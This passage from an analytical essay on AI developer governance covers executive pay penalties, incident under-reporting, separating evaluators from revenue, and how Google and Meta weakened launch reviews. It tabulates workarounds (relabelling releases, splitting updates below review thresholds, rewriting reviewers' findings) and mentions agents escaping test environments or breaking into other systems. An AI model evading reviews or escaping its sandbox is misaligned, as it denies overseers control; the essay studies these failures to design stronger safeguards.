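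The lever suits failures that are frequent and easy to attribute. An AI developer could apply it to late security fixes, skipped tests, internal use before the required review, and agents that broke into other companies' systems. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face became public within days, so a pay committee could easily have acted within the time limit, but it would still have had to decide whose judgement was at fault.

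Forfeiture can also help deter rare disasters if it penalises skipped precautions, whether or not harm follows. An executive who launches without a mandatory review may have only a 2% chance of causing traceable harm, but an auditor with access to the launch records might have a 90% chance of finding that the review never happened. The forfeiture needed then falls from $250 million to about $5.6 million, which many executives could pay. This works only if the precaution reduces the danger and the executive can't turn it into a formality.

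### Bonuses that discourage reporting

Paying people for a good safety record gives them a reason not to report problems. Factories have offered prizes or bonuses for low injury rates for decades. Under these schemes, a worker who reports a hurt back may cost the whole team its bonus.

*Under-Reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace* (Pransky and colleagues, 1999) used questionnaires and interviews to look for unreported injuries and illnesses at three industrial plants. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but more than 85% had work-related symptoms, and 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisal and a belief that pain was a normal part of the job. Managers were aiming for zero reported injuries. Pransky and colleagues concluded that safety incentives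 had an indirect but significant harmful effect on reporting.

The study covered only three plants, so it can't separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the rest of the management culture. There is also little wider evidence. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found only two studies that had tested whether safety incentive programmes affected injury reporting, and neither found a relationship. Several experts it consulted still thought that rewards for low injury rates discouraged reporting. This effect is plausible enough that a developer should design its bonuses to avoid it, but its size is uncertain.

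A good record on small accidents can also hide a large one. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010 and killed eleven people. The company still called 2010 its best year for safety, based on its overall accident statistics, and paid its executives part of their safety bonus. The executives gave the money to the victims' families after public criticism.

Under-reporting would be a particular risk at AI developers because they find many incidents in their own logs. If executives lost pay for every "serious incident", a manager could lower the number of reported incidents without reducing the danger, either by calling an agent's escape from its test environment a software bug or by no longer looking for such escapes.

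One solution is to reduce the penalty for failures that executives report themselves. Suppose an executive would lose $10 million if someone else discovered an incident, and believes there is a 30% chance of that. Hiding it has an expected cost of $3 million, so the executive has a financial reason to report only if the penalty for reporting is lower than that. But a low penalty for reported failures also weakens the incentive to prevent them. A company can ease this conflict by improving its monitoring. If the chance of discovery rose to 80%, the executive would have a financial reason to report at any penalty below $8 million.

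American aviation regulators make a similar trade. Pilots can report safety problems in confidence to a system run by NASA, and regulators generally waive the penalty for an unintentional, non-criminal violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI developer could likewise protect engineers who promptly report mistakes, pay bonuses for finding dangerous behaviour in a model before release, and reserve its largest forfeitures for concealment.

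The UK's new rule on managers' pay penalises managers for failures below them, which gives them a stronger reason to prevent those failures but also a stronger reason to keep subordinates quiet. The PRA partly counters this by expecting banks to consider cutting the pay of people who knew of a problem and didn't escalate it. At an AI developer, reports could also go straight to the board's safety committee, and someone outside the executive's chain of command could decide how serious each incident was. The executive would then have much less opportunity to protect a bonus by classifying an incident as less serious than it was.

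## Separating research from revenue: DeepMind and Wall Street analysts

Someone outside an executive's chain of command can judge an incident more freely than a subordinate can, but their salary still comes from product sales. Separating research from revenue is meant to weaken this dependence. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, sought a strong form of separation for years but didn't get it. In 2003, regulators made Wall Street investment banks separate their stock analysts from their bankers, and economists have measured the effect on the analysts' recommendations.

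### Four kinds of separation

Researchers can be separate from a commercial business in at least four ways:

- **Legal entity.** The researchers work for an organisation with its own directors. This gives little protection if a parent company chooses those directors.
- **Funding.** The research budget doesn't rise and fall with a product's sales, and the people who run the product don't set it.
- **Reporting line.** The researchers' managers have no responsibility for sales, at least up to some senior level.
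- **Access to product plans.** Researchers don't learn launch dates or revenue forecasts, and product staff can't lobby them about work in progress.

An organisation can have one of these without the others. A subsidiary can have its own directors but depend entirely on its parent for funding. A reserved share of compute protects part of a team's funding without changing whom the team reports to.

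### DeepMind's talks with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. After Google bought the company, Hassabis said publicly that the terms ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology and that Google had agreed to an ethics board. DeepMind declined to name the board's members. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that a contract between the two companies gave this board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. The claim rests on an unnamed source, and the contract isn't public.

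Accounts of the talks that followed also rely mainly on unnamed people. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a May 2021 Wall Street Journal article, which reported that the founders had sought a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use because they believed no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. According to people familiar with the matter, Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. He added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

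Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to CFR, the American think tank where Mallaby works. A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong says that Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. The book gives part of the story a named source in Hassabis, but he has a stake in how people remember it.

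DeepMind had little leverage in the talks. Its UK accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million on revenue of £266 million, and the revenue came from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. The group also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind's leaders could threaten to leave and take researchers with them, but they couldn't have run the laboratory for long without Google or another rich backer.

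After the talks, in April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" around the time of the merger, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The merger may have helped safety by putting Hassabis in charge of the unit that built Google's main AI models. He could slow a model down, whereas the head of a separate laboratory could only have advised against releasing it. But this influence depended on Hassabis keeping the job, and in August 2026 he gave up day-to-day control to become the unit's chairman, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly hadn't changed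 and that his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the plans for Gemini, Google's family of models.

Google has also changed other rules in ways that suit a company competing with rivals. In February 2025 it dropped a public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. It is unclear whether the 2014 ban on military use still applies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for them to publish. They described a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that the company considered strategic, and a reluctance to release results that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. DeepMind said that its updated policies still let its teams publish.

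Those two restrictions affect safety differently. Holding back a paper on how to build better models may slow competitors down, which could be good. But separation is supposed to protect findings such as evidence that Gemini is less safe than a competing model, and the other restriction would hide them.

### No products, or capped profits

Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, took a more radical approach when he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that short-term commercial pressure couldn't distort the research.

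SSI still needed money, and by November 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. Investors had reportedly valued it at $32 billion in spring 2025. An investor who bought in at that price and wanted a 20% annual return would need the company to be worth roughly $198 billion after ten years. SSI's investors have agreed to wait, so the company is not under pressure to produce quarterly sales, though it is still under pressure to succeed eventually. Alphabet is one of those investors, and Google supplies SSI with AI chips through its cloud business.

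Sutskever has also become less sure of the original plan. In a November 2025 interview, he said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, and he left open the possibility that SSI would release something earlier.

OpenAI kept its products but limited what investors could earn from them. From 2019 its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Below that limit, an extra dollar of profit was worth as much to an investor as in any other company, so the cap did little to reduce everyday pressure for sales. It would have mattered if OpenAI had become profitable enough for investors to reach the limit. The company's reorganisation in October 2025 ended the cap by replacing the capped stakes with ordinary shares.

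The table compares these arrangements with the one that regulators imposed on Wall Street.

| | Legal entity | Funding | Reporting line | Product plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind before the merger | Subsidiary that Alphabet wholly owned | Alphabet | Own chief executive, under Alphabet's leaders | Partly separate |
| Google DeepMind since August 2026 | Part of Google | Google | Head reports to Google's chief executive | Head is responsible for Gemini |
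| SSI under its 2024 plan | Independent | Investors, no sales | Founders | None before superintelligence |
| OpenAI under the profit cap | Company that a nonprofit controlled | Investors and sales, with capped returns | Same executives as products | Shared |
| Analysts under the 2003 settlement | Same firm as the bankers | Senior management, without the bankers | Research managers | Firewalls and restricted contact |

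### The 2003 settlement

An investment bank earns fees by helping companies sell shares or buy other companies. It also employs analysts who publish ratings of those companies' shares. A company's managers prefer a bank whose analyst likes their stock, so an honest "sell" rating could lose the bank a large fee. An evaluator at an AI developer is in a similar position when a bad test result would delay a launch.

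US regulators alleged that bankers at ten large firms had improperly influenced analysts from about mid-1999 to mid-2001. The firms settled in April 2003 without admitting or denying this, and two more settled in 2004. The terms appear in the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), a press release from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The ten firms had to pay about $1.4 billion and accept these changes, among others:

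- Senior management set the research budget without input from bankers and without regard to specific banking revenue.
- Analysts' pay could not depend on banking revenue, and bankers had no role in judging analysts' performance.
- Research managers alone decided whether to stop covering a company.
- Analysts could not help bankers to win clients or market a share offering.
- Research and banking occupied separate premises, with firewalls that restricted contact.

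The firms also had to publish their analysts' past ratings and, for five years, offer customers research from at least three independent firms. Analysts and bankers were separated by funding, reporting line and access to plans, but they still worked for the same company, without a separate legal entity.

Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, summarises a study of the settlement's effects that she conducted with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller. They compared each analyst's recommendations from 1998 to 2009 with the median rating of the same stock. Before the settlement, analysts gave higher ratings to companies that did business with their own bank. At the 12 banks in the settlement, this bias then fell by as much as 81%, and by the end of the period it had disappeared.

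It remained strong at other banks, although industry-wide rules introduced at about the same time were also meant to keep bankers away from research. A written separation rule therefore wasn't enough. The 12 banks had stricter terms, but most had also paid large penalties and all had attracted bad publicity, so it is hard to tell which of these changed their analysts' behaviour. Larocque and her co-authors emphasise the higher expected cost of publishing biased research. If they are right, an AI developer that voluntarily copied the organisational terms, with no penalty for breaking them, might get results closer to those of the other banks.

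*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, an earlier study by Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), found that analysts with a business relationship were no longer more likely to issue optimistic ratings but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Larocque's study still found excess optimism outside the 12 banks, perhaps because it treated those banks separately and counted more kinds of relationship, including debt sales and merger advice. Both studies found that some bias survived the reforms. Reluctance to be pessimistic is the more worrying bias for AI safety, because an evaluator's most important job is to say when a model isn't safe.

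### What the banks lost

Kadan and colleagues found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative after the reforms, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Recommendations as a whole became less informative, though the shift away from optimism made them less biased.

Separation may not have caused all of this loss, because many firms moved from a five-step rating scale to a three-step one at the same time. That change cut the maximum information in a rating from about 2.3 bits (log₂5) to about 1.6 bits (log₂3). An AI developer could avoid this part of the problem by asking its evaluators for detailed findings instead of a pass or fail.

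*The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2016), a doctoral thesis, finds that the ban on linking analysts' pay to banking revenue caused many top-ranked analysts to leave the industry. The reforms also raised firms' costs and contributed to a fall in research coverage. AI developers could similarly struggle to keep evaluators, who can often earn valuable stock by working on products instead. A willing developer could pay evaluators as much as product staff without tying their pay to launches.

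After the settlement, the banks' analysts also found a new way to express enthusiasm by labeling some stocks "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* finds that these were more likely to be stocks of investment banking clients, but also that they had more investment value than ordinary "buy" recommendations. The label was therefore informative, but still partly influenced by the old conflict of interest. Unlike ordinary investors, professional investors could tell good top picks from bad ones. Something similar could happen at an AI developer that protected an evaluator's formal verdict but let product managers edit the summary that executives read.

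It is also uncertain how much harm the original bias did. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) confirms that banking conflicts made analysts too optimistic. But it also finds that share prices and trading responded less to analysts with conflicts, even during the late-1990s stock bubble, which suggests that investors had largely allowed for the bias. An AI developer's customers would find it much harder to discount an overconfident safety report, because they see few such reports and years may pass before anyone learns whether one was wrong.

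### The settlement's end

The settlement's restrictions no longer apply. The duty to provide independent research expired in July 2009 for most of the firms, according to the SEC's *Research Analyst Regulation* (2011), and a court loosened other terms in March 2010. The remaining firms asked the court in June and December 2025 to end the rest, and the SEC consented on 5 December, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). A federal judge in New York granted the request in Morgan Stanley's case on 16 December, according to an NYU database of enforcement cases.

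The general industry rule, Rule 2241, remains in force. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, adopted it in 2015. In *Time to Move On*, Cook defends ending the settlement, but he is FINRA's chief executive and so is also defending his own organisation's rule. The rule still bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and bars analysts from seeking banking business. It applies to more than 250 firms that the settlement never covered.

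The main protection that disappeared is chaperoning, which required a compliance officer or lawyer to be present when analysts and bankers communicated. The banks had argued that this obstructed harmless conversations, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, objected to its removal. Cook replies that the settlement didn't prevent violations in 2014, when analysts at several of the settling firms broke the rules on soliciting business while competing for work on a share offering. That is a fair point about one offering, but it doesn't show how many other violations chaperoning prevented.

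Larocque's findings about banks outside the settlement give some reason to worry about relying on a general rule. But her data end in 2009, six years before Rule 2241 took its current form, so the newer rule may work better. Bias could also return slowly now that the stricter terms are gone. Researchers will need some years to collect enough recommendations from after the change to find out.

The settlement's core restrictions lasted more than 22 years, far longer than DeepMind's hopes of independence. The banks needed a court's permission to remove the restrictions. DeepMind's founders had negotiated with their own owner, Google, and no regulator could hold it to its promises.

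### Where the pressure goes

Critics of separation argue that a frontier laboratory can't escape commercial pressure because computing power costs so much. A laboratory without its own revenue needs a patron, and the patron will want something in return. The histories of DeepMind and SSI support this, though SSI's patrons are more patient. The newest example is Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief AI scientist, left Google to start it in August 2026. He told The New York Times that it might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. But Axios reports that Google will invest in the company and provide its cloud computing, so some of its money will still come from Google even though it is legally separate.

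A large enough endowment would solve the problem in principle. A laboratory that spent $10 billion a year could fund itself with a 5% annual payout from a $200 billion endowment. Not For Private Gain puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to that amount, but the stake is worth that much only because investors expect OpenAI to make a lot of money. A foundation that gradually sold its shares would become more independent but give up some control over the company.

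On Wall Street, some of the pressure on analysts did move from banking to trading. Brokerage commissions also pay for research, and there is evidence that they encourage optimistic recommendations. *Brokers’ Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations* (2013) found that the share of "buy" ratings at 50 large brokers rose between 2003 and 2011, while the percentage of those ratings given to banking clients fell. This fits a shift from pleasing banking clients to encouraging trading, although changes in the stock market and the number of deals could also explain it. Still, the critics' claim that separation only moves the pressure is too strong, because the bias towards banking clients fell sharply even though the banks continued to pay their analysts.

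A more positive argument for keeping research close to products is that sales pay for safety research and customers find faults that a laboratory would miss. Both cases support the point about funding. Google's advertising profits paid for years of unprofitable research at DeepMind, and research coverage on Wall Street shrank when analysts could no longer help to win banking fees. Safety research that brings in no revenue could also be easy to cut unless it has a protected budget.

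The claim about finding faults is harder to test with these cases. Sutskever's growing interest in gradual release suggests that even a laboratory designed to avoid products may want outside users. But a developer could let its safety team learn from every customer complaint and incident report while keeping the team's pay and promotions independent of revenue. Analysts' stock ratings became less informative, which might be evidence that analysts lost useful contact with bankers, but the rating scale also changed, so this is hard to judge.

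### Separating only the evaluators

A developer could separate only the people who judge whether a model is safe, which would cost much less than separating a whole laboratory. If it employed 300 evaluators at $1 million each a year and gave them $200 million of computing power, the total would be $500 million a year, a twentieth of the $10 billion laboratory's budget. The company could promise that funding five years ahead without becoming much less competitive.

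The Wall Street evidence fits this proposal better than any other, since stock analysts were evaluators working inside a commercial firm. DeepMind's failure is weak evidence against it, because DeepMind made a much larger demand, for control over how Google used its most powerful technology. The board could set the evaluators' budget, and product managers could be barred from influencing the evaluators' pay or the wording of their reports. Evaluators would not need to know how much money a delay would cost, but they would still need to know what a model is for and who will use it in order to test the right things.

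Copying the banks' firewalls completely would be a mistake, though, because an engineer who has to fix a dangerous behaviour needs to ask the evaluator exactly how it appeared. The company could allow those conversations freely and keep a record of any conversation in which a product manager disputes a finding before the evaluators finish their report.

Separating evaluators from revenue would not remove commercial pressure from the choice of what to build. A company could have honest test results for every model and still train more dangerous models than a less commercial laboratory would. Researchers who depend on revenue targets might also neglect a safety method that takes five years to develop. For these problems, protecting evaluators is a poor substitute for protecting long-term research, even if it is much easier.

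Separation could also take years to work. Larocque found that the bias remaining at the 12 banks just after the settlement seemed to come from analysts who had worked there before it, while analysts hired later showed none. A developer that moves its existing evaluators into a new department may therefore see little change at first, and would probably do better to hire some evaluators, including the person in charge, from outside.

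## How launch reviews are bypassed: Google and Meta

Independent evaluators make a company safer only if launches must go through their review and their findings reach the people who decide whether to launch. Google and Meta are two of the best-documented examples of companies weakening or bypassing their reviews, although both dispute parts of these accounts.

### Bard's risk assessment

Google had no rival product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The next month, Google's leaders declared a "code red". They decided that the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment", according to Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. That December, Jen Gennai, who led the group that upheld Google's AI principles, told its members that faster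 releases might need some compromises. Google scored products on their readiness for launch. Child safety still required a score of 100%, but she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", her term for reducing bias.

Google managers also told staff to work at "Bard speed", named after the chatbot the company was building. Victor reports in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that legal reviews of new features could start and end in a day.

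In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers assessed Bard and recommended blocking its release. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* cites two people familiar with the process who said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the analysis and actually added risks to it. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, reviewers weren't supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed. Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) reports that she also said she had escalated the analysis to a committee of senior product, research and business leaders, who approved a limited launch. Google said it had limited the release because of these debates.

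The two sides disagree about whether the edited document was milder. But Gennai's explanation is a reason for leaving the recommendation out, so it doesn't contradict the claim that she removed it. If she did, the senior leaders could have read the document without learning that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch.

In 2020, when Google had no ChatGPT to compete with, it judged an earlier chatbot, Meena, too risky to release, according to three people with knowledge of the process who spoke to The New York Times. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told executives on its technology review council that releasing AI was the company's priority, according to a recording of Gennai describing the meeting. Google may have had other reasons to hold Meena back, but the contrast fits a review process that works only until delaying a product would hurt the business. Ethics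 reviews were also almost entirely voluntary, two employees told Bloomberg, except for research papers, the cloud business and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's limitations and safety tests. In July 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). It made similar promises at the Seoul summit.

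The card arrived 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. Google added a 17-page document with specific results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said there had been no card at first because the release was "experimental", meaning a limited rollout to collect feedback. But TIME reported that Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before she said this.

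Google's naming makes the distinction look even weaker. A footnote in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, an updated version of the card, explains that the model Google first called "Preview" was now "Experimental (03-25)". This supports the view in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, that the experimental model and the one in the April card were essentially the same.

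Google denied breaking its commitments and said it had tested the model before release. If so, Google ran the tests, but people outside the company didn't have the evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got access only after the release. That isn't clearly a breach, because the Seoul text calls for companies to consider external evaluations "as appropriate". It also calls for them to explain whether governments take part in testing, and Google didn't answer reporters' questions about this in April. Google told TIME about the institute's access that August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its pledges.

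Fortune reported that a Google spokesperson said the company would publish its more complete safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that variants trained further for coding or cybersecurity might therefore get no separate published results, even though such training can markedly change a model's behaviour.

Google's reporting has improved since then. According to Willison, it had a model card ready on the day it released Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. For Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026, it published a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi welcomed the report but complained that he often couldn't tell what its scores meant.

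### Meta's automated reviews

For years, Meta's product teams couldn't send an update to billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. The assessors asked whether a change to Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

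Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then verifies that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, called the report a mischaracterisation in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said AI was not making risk decisions at Meta. By his account, staff wrote rules in advance, software applied them, and people examined whatever the software flagged or the rules didn't cover. His example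 was standard rules on deleting data, which he said a system can apply more reliably than employees who have to remember them.

Both descriptions could be accurate. The system depends on how well the questionnaire and rules classify projects, because a risky project classified as routine may never reach a person. Suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes, 30 of them seriously risky, and the system sends 24 of those 30 to human reviewers. The other six are among the 900 changes that get automated approval. If auditors check a random 5% of those 900, they have only about a one in four chance of finding any of the six (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). Auditors would do better to concentrate on projects that only just qualified as low risk.

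These reviews covered changes to apps, so they are indirect evidence about frontier models. But the documents also showed that Meta was considering automating AI safety reviews, and other developers that frequently release models could be tempted to adopt the same system.

### Seven workarounds

The cases at Google and Meta, together with OpenAI's limited rules for internal models, illustrate seven workarounds.

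| Workaround | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relabelling a release | The team calls it experimental or minor, so a lighter rule applies | Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as "experimental", without a card |
| Splitting a launch | The team divides a big change into steps that each fall below the review threshold | Full reports "once per model family" could let Google add variants without new ones |
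| Shortening the test period | The review happens, but with too little time to find much | Google completed some legal reviews for Bard in a day |
| Choosing who reviews | The team picks a lenient reviewer, or none | Meta's product teams decide whether to ask for a human review |
| Rewriting the finding | A manager edits the reviewers' conclusion before it reaches the decision makers | Gennai allegedly removed the advice to block Bard |
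| Appealing over the reviewer | Senior people who want the launch take over the decision | Google's product, research and business leaders approved Bard |
| Using the model internally first | Staff use the model before the release rules apply | OpenAI's legally enforceable framework covers internal models only in some cases |

Some of these examples are stronger than others. The splitting example shows that Google had an opportunity to avoid a review, but there is no public evidence that it did so. One day may be long enough for the legal review of a small feature, but OpenAI's one week of testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks is harder to defend. An appeal can be legitimate, because reviewers make mistakes and someone has to settle disagreements. It becomes a workaround when the people hearing it all have reasons to launch, or when they don't see the original objection.

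A team can avoid review by splitting a large change into smaller updates. If a developer reviews a model only when it scores at least 10% higher than the previous version on a test of dangerous capability, a team could release five updates, each scoring 9% higher than the last, without triggering a review. The final model would score 54% higher than the original (1.09⁵ ≈ 1.54).

Internal use is often worthwhile. Google asked employees to try Bard before its launch, and one found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash. A chatbot's bad advice does little harm when the user is a tester looking for faults. But a model that can act on other computers can do harm even when only testers are using it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

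### Why well-meaning staff do this

Few of the people involved are trying to evade safety rules. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former members of responsible AI teams at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. The interviewees generally described product staff as friendly and willing to help, but still struggled to get their recommendations adopted, for three main reasons.

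Launch dates took priority over ethics reviews. Leaders set the dates to impress investors, and teams often asked for a review after training a model but before deploying it. By then, acting on even a good suggestion would delay the launch. One interviewee said that nobody was hostile, but that teams would answer, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

Companies also judged staff by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, but the benefits of an ethics review are hard to count. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes this mismatch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, similarly told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy.

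Frequent reorganisations made both problems worse, because ethics staff rarely had formal authority and depended on personal relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee left his company because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel its launch, and he had no protection if he did.

The study has important limits. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to be interviewed, often because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or freer to talk because they had already left. The interviewees worked mainly on fairness and similar issues at companies with at least 6,000 employees, so a smaller developer worried about catastrophic risk could behave differently. But the interviewees' complaints match Bloomberg's reporting on Google, in which a former employee said asking to work on fairness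 had hurt their performance review.

Reviewers are also outnumbered. Bloomberg cites an estimate by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, that 30 researchers were building AI for every one focused on safety. If each of the 30 made one change a month that took a day to review, one reviewer would need 30 working days to check them all, and a month has about 21. The reviewer would have to skip some changes, hurry, or let the builders assess themselves.

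Research on privacy supports the same conclusion. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the law professor Ari Waldman studied technologists and the lawyers who draft privacy notices, and found that privacy barely figured in product design. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that trainings, audits and paper trails often substitute for real protection. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had earlier concluded, more hopefully, that chief privacy officers with real authority were getting privacy built into products. They focused on the officers, while Waldman looked at the people doing the design work. That may explain much of the disagreement, and it suggests that a board shouldn't rely on a safety executive's description of how reviews work.

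### Decoupling

Ali and colleagues explain their findings with decoupling, a concept the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced in 1977. Organisations adopt formal policies partly to look legitimate to outsiders, then keep those policies separate from daily work. For instance, a school principal may announce a new teaching policy but rarely visit classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

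Later work by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguishes policies that staff don't follow from policies that staff follow but that achieve little. An AI developer that skips a required review has the first problem. A developer that completes every review on time but never changes a launch as a result has the second, which is harder for an outsider to notice because all the paperwork exists.

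Decoupling predicts that public pressure will produce new committees, frameworks and reports more often than it changes launches. It also predicts that this gap will be widest where results are hard to measure, as they are in AI safety, and that safety staff will become isolated from product staff. Ali and colleagues found a hint of this isolation when they asked ten product managers at large technology companies about responsible AI teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team at their company. The managers came from the researchers' own networks, so this evidence is little more than anecdotal.

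The theory is also hard to disprove, because a critic could call a missing safety report decoupling and then dismiss a 217-page one as ceremony. A fairer test would compare what reviewers asked for with what the company changed. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that weren't implemented, but that figure doesn't measure what share of recommendations companies ignored. Google's decision not to release Meena is evidence against the strongest version of the theory, because the company's review seems to have changed the outcome.

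### Which levers attract which workarounds

How a team bypasses a review probably depends on which lever constrains it. A release veto gives people a reason to relabel a release, split it up or use the model internally, all of which avoid the veto. If a board can cancel pay based on recorded findings, people have more reason to rewrite those findings. Changing who sits on the board has a similar weakness, because even cautious directors mostly see summaries that management has prepared. If evaluators are independent of revenue, a product team can't easily influence their verdict, but it can consult them late or appeal to someone more senior. A protected compute share gives testers the chips they need but doesn't give them more time before a launch.

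A default block, meaning that a launch can't proceed until a reviewer approves it, counters several of these. Meta's earlier process worked this way. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required assessments early in development and committee approval for sensitive uses, and they mostly liked the arrangement. Their opinions don't show whether it reduced harm. A comparison of Meta's launches before and after the change would be more informative, but none has been published.

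If the block applied to any model that more than, say, 10,000 people outside the company could use, the company couldn't avoid it by calling a model experimental. If reviewers compared each update with the last version they had fully reviewed, rather than the one just before it, the five-step example would trigger a review at the second step, when the model was about 19% above the reviewed version.

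Logging overrides is meant to address rewritten findings and quiet appeals. Reviewers' original text would stay in the file, managers could add corrections under their own names, and anyone who approved a launch against the reviewers' advice would sign an explanation. Under such a rule, Gennai could still have corrected her reviewers' mistakes, and the senior leaders would have seen both versions. None of the field studies tested logging, so the case for it rests on reasoning, but it takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

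Moving reviewers out of the product budget is the lever with the best evidence, although that evidence is about Wall Street analysts, and penalties and bad publicity may explain part of the analysts' improvement. Legal duties may help too. According to Meta's documents, decisions about products and data in the European Union, which regulates online platforms more strictly, would stay with the company's Irish headquarters.

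### When skipping a review is reasonable

Some reviews waste time, and employees who avoid them may be helping the company. A former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's engineers could find it hard to get access to the company's best models, and some started by experimenting with other companies' models. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager for Google's chatbots, saw positive changes from the new urgency. At Meta, automation could free reviewers from repetitive cases. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that it could cut duplicated work, though she wanted people to keep checking it.

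This defence is strong for routine changes, and a company can test it against its own records. If reviewers have examined 500 similar updates and never found a serious problem, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% (roughly 3 ÷ 500) of such updates have a serious problem that its reviewers would catch. That may be enough to drop the review for a new Instagram button, but not for a model that could help people carry out serious cyberattacks, because even a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe could justify a week's delay.

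The defence is also much weaker when a product team decides, close to its own deadline, that a particular review is useless. The team knows what it will lose from the delay but may not know what the reviewers would have found. A company that wants less process can exempt a whole class of launches from a review in advance, give its reasons in writing, and restore the review if an exempt launch goes wrong.

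## Rewriting the rule itself: Anthropic's pause pledge

A company's leaders can change a safety rule they dislike, while a product team has to find a way around it. Changes to Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, are unusually well documented. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and had revised it seven times by the end of May 2026.

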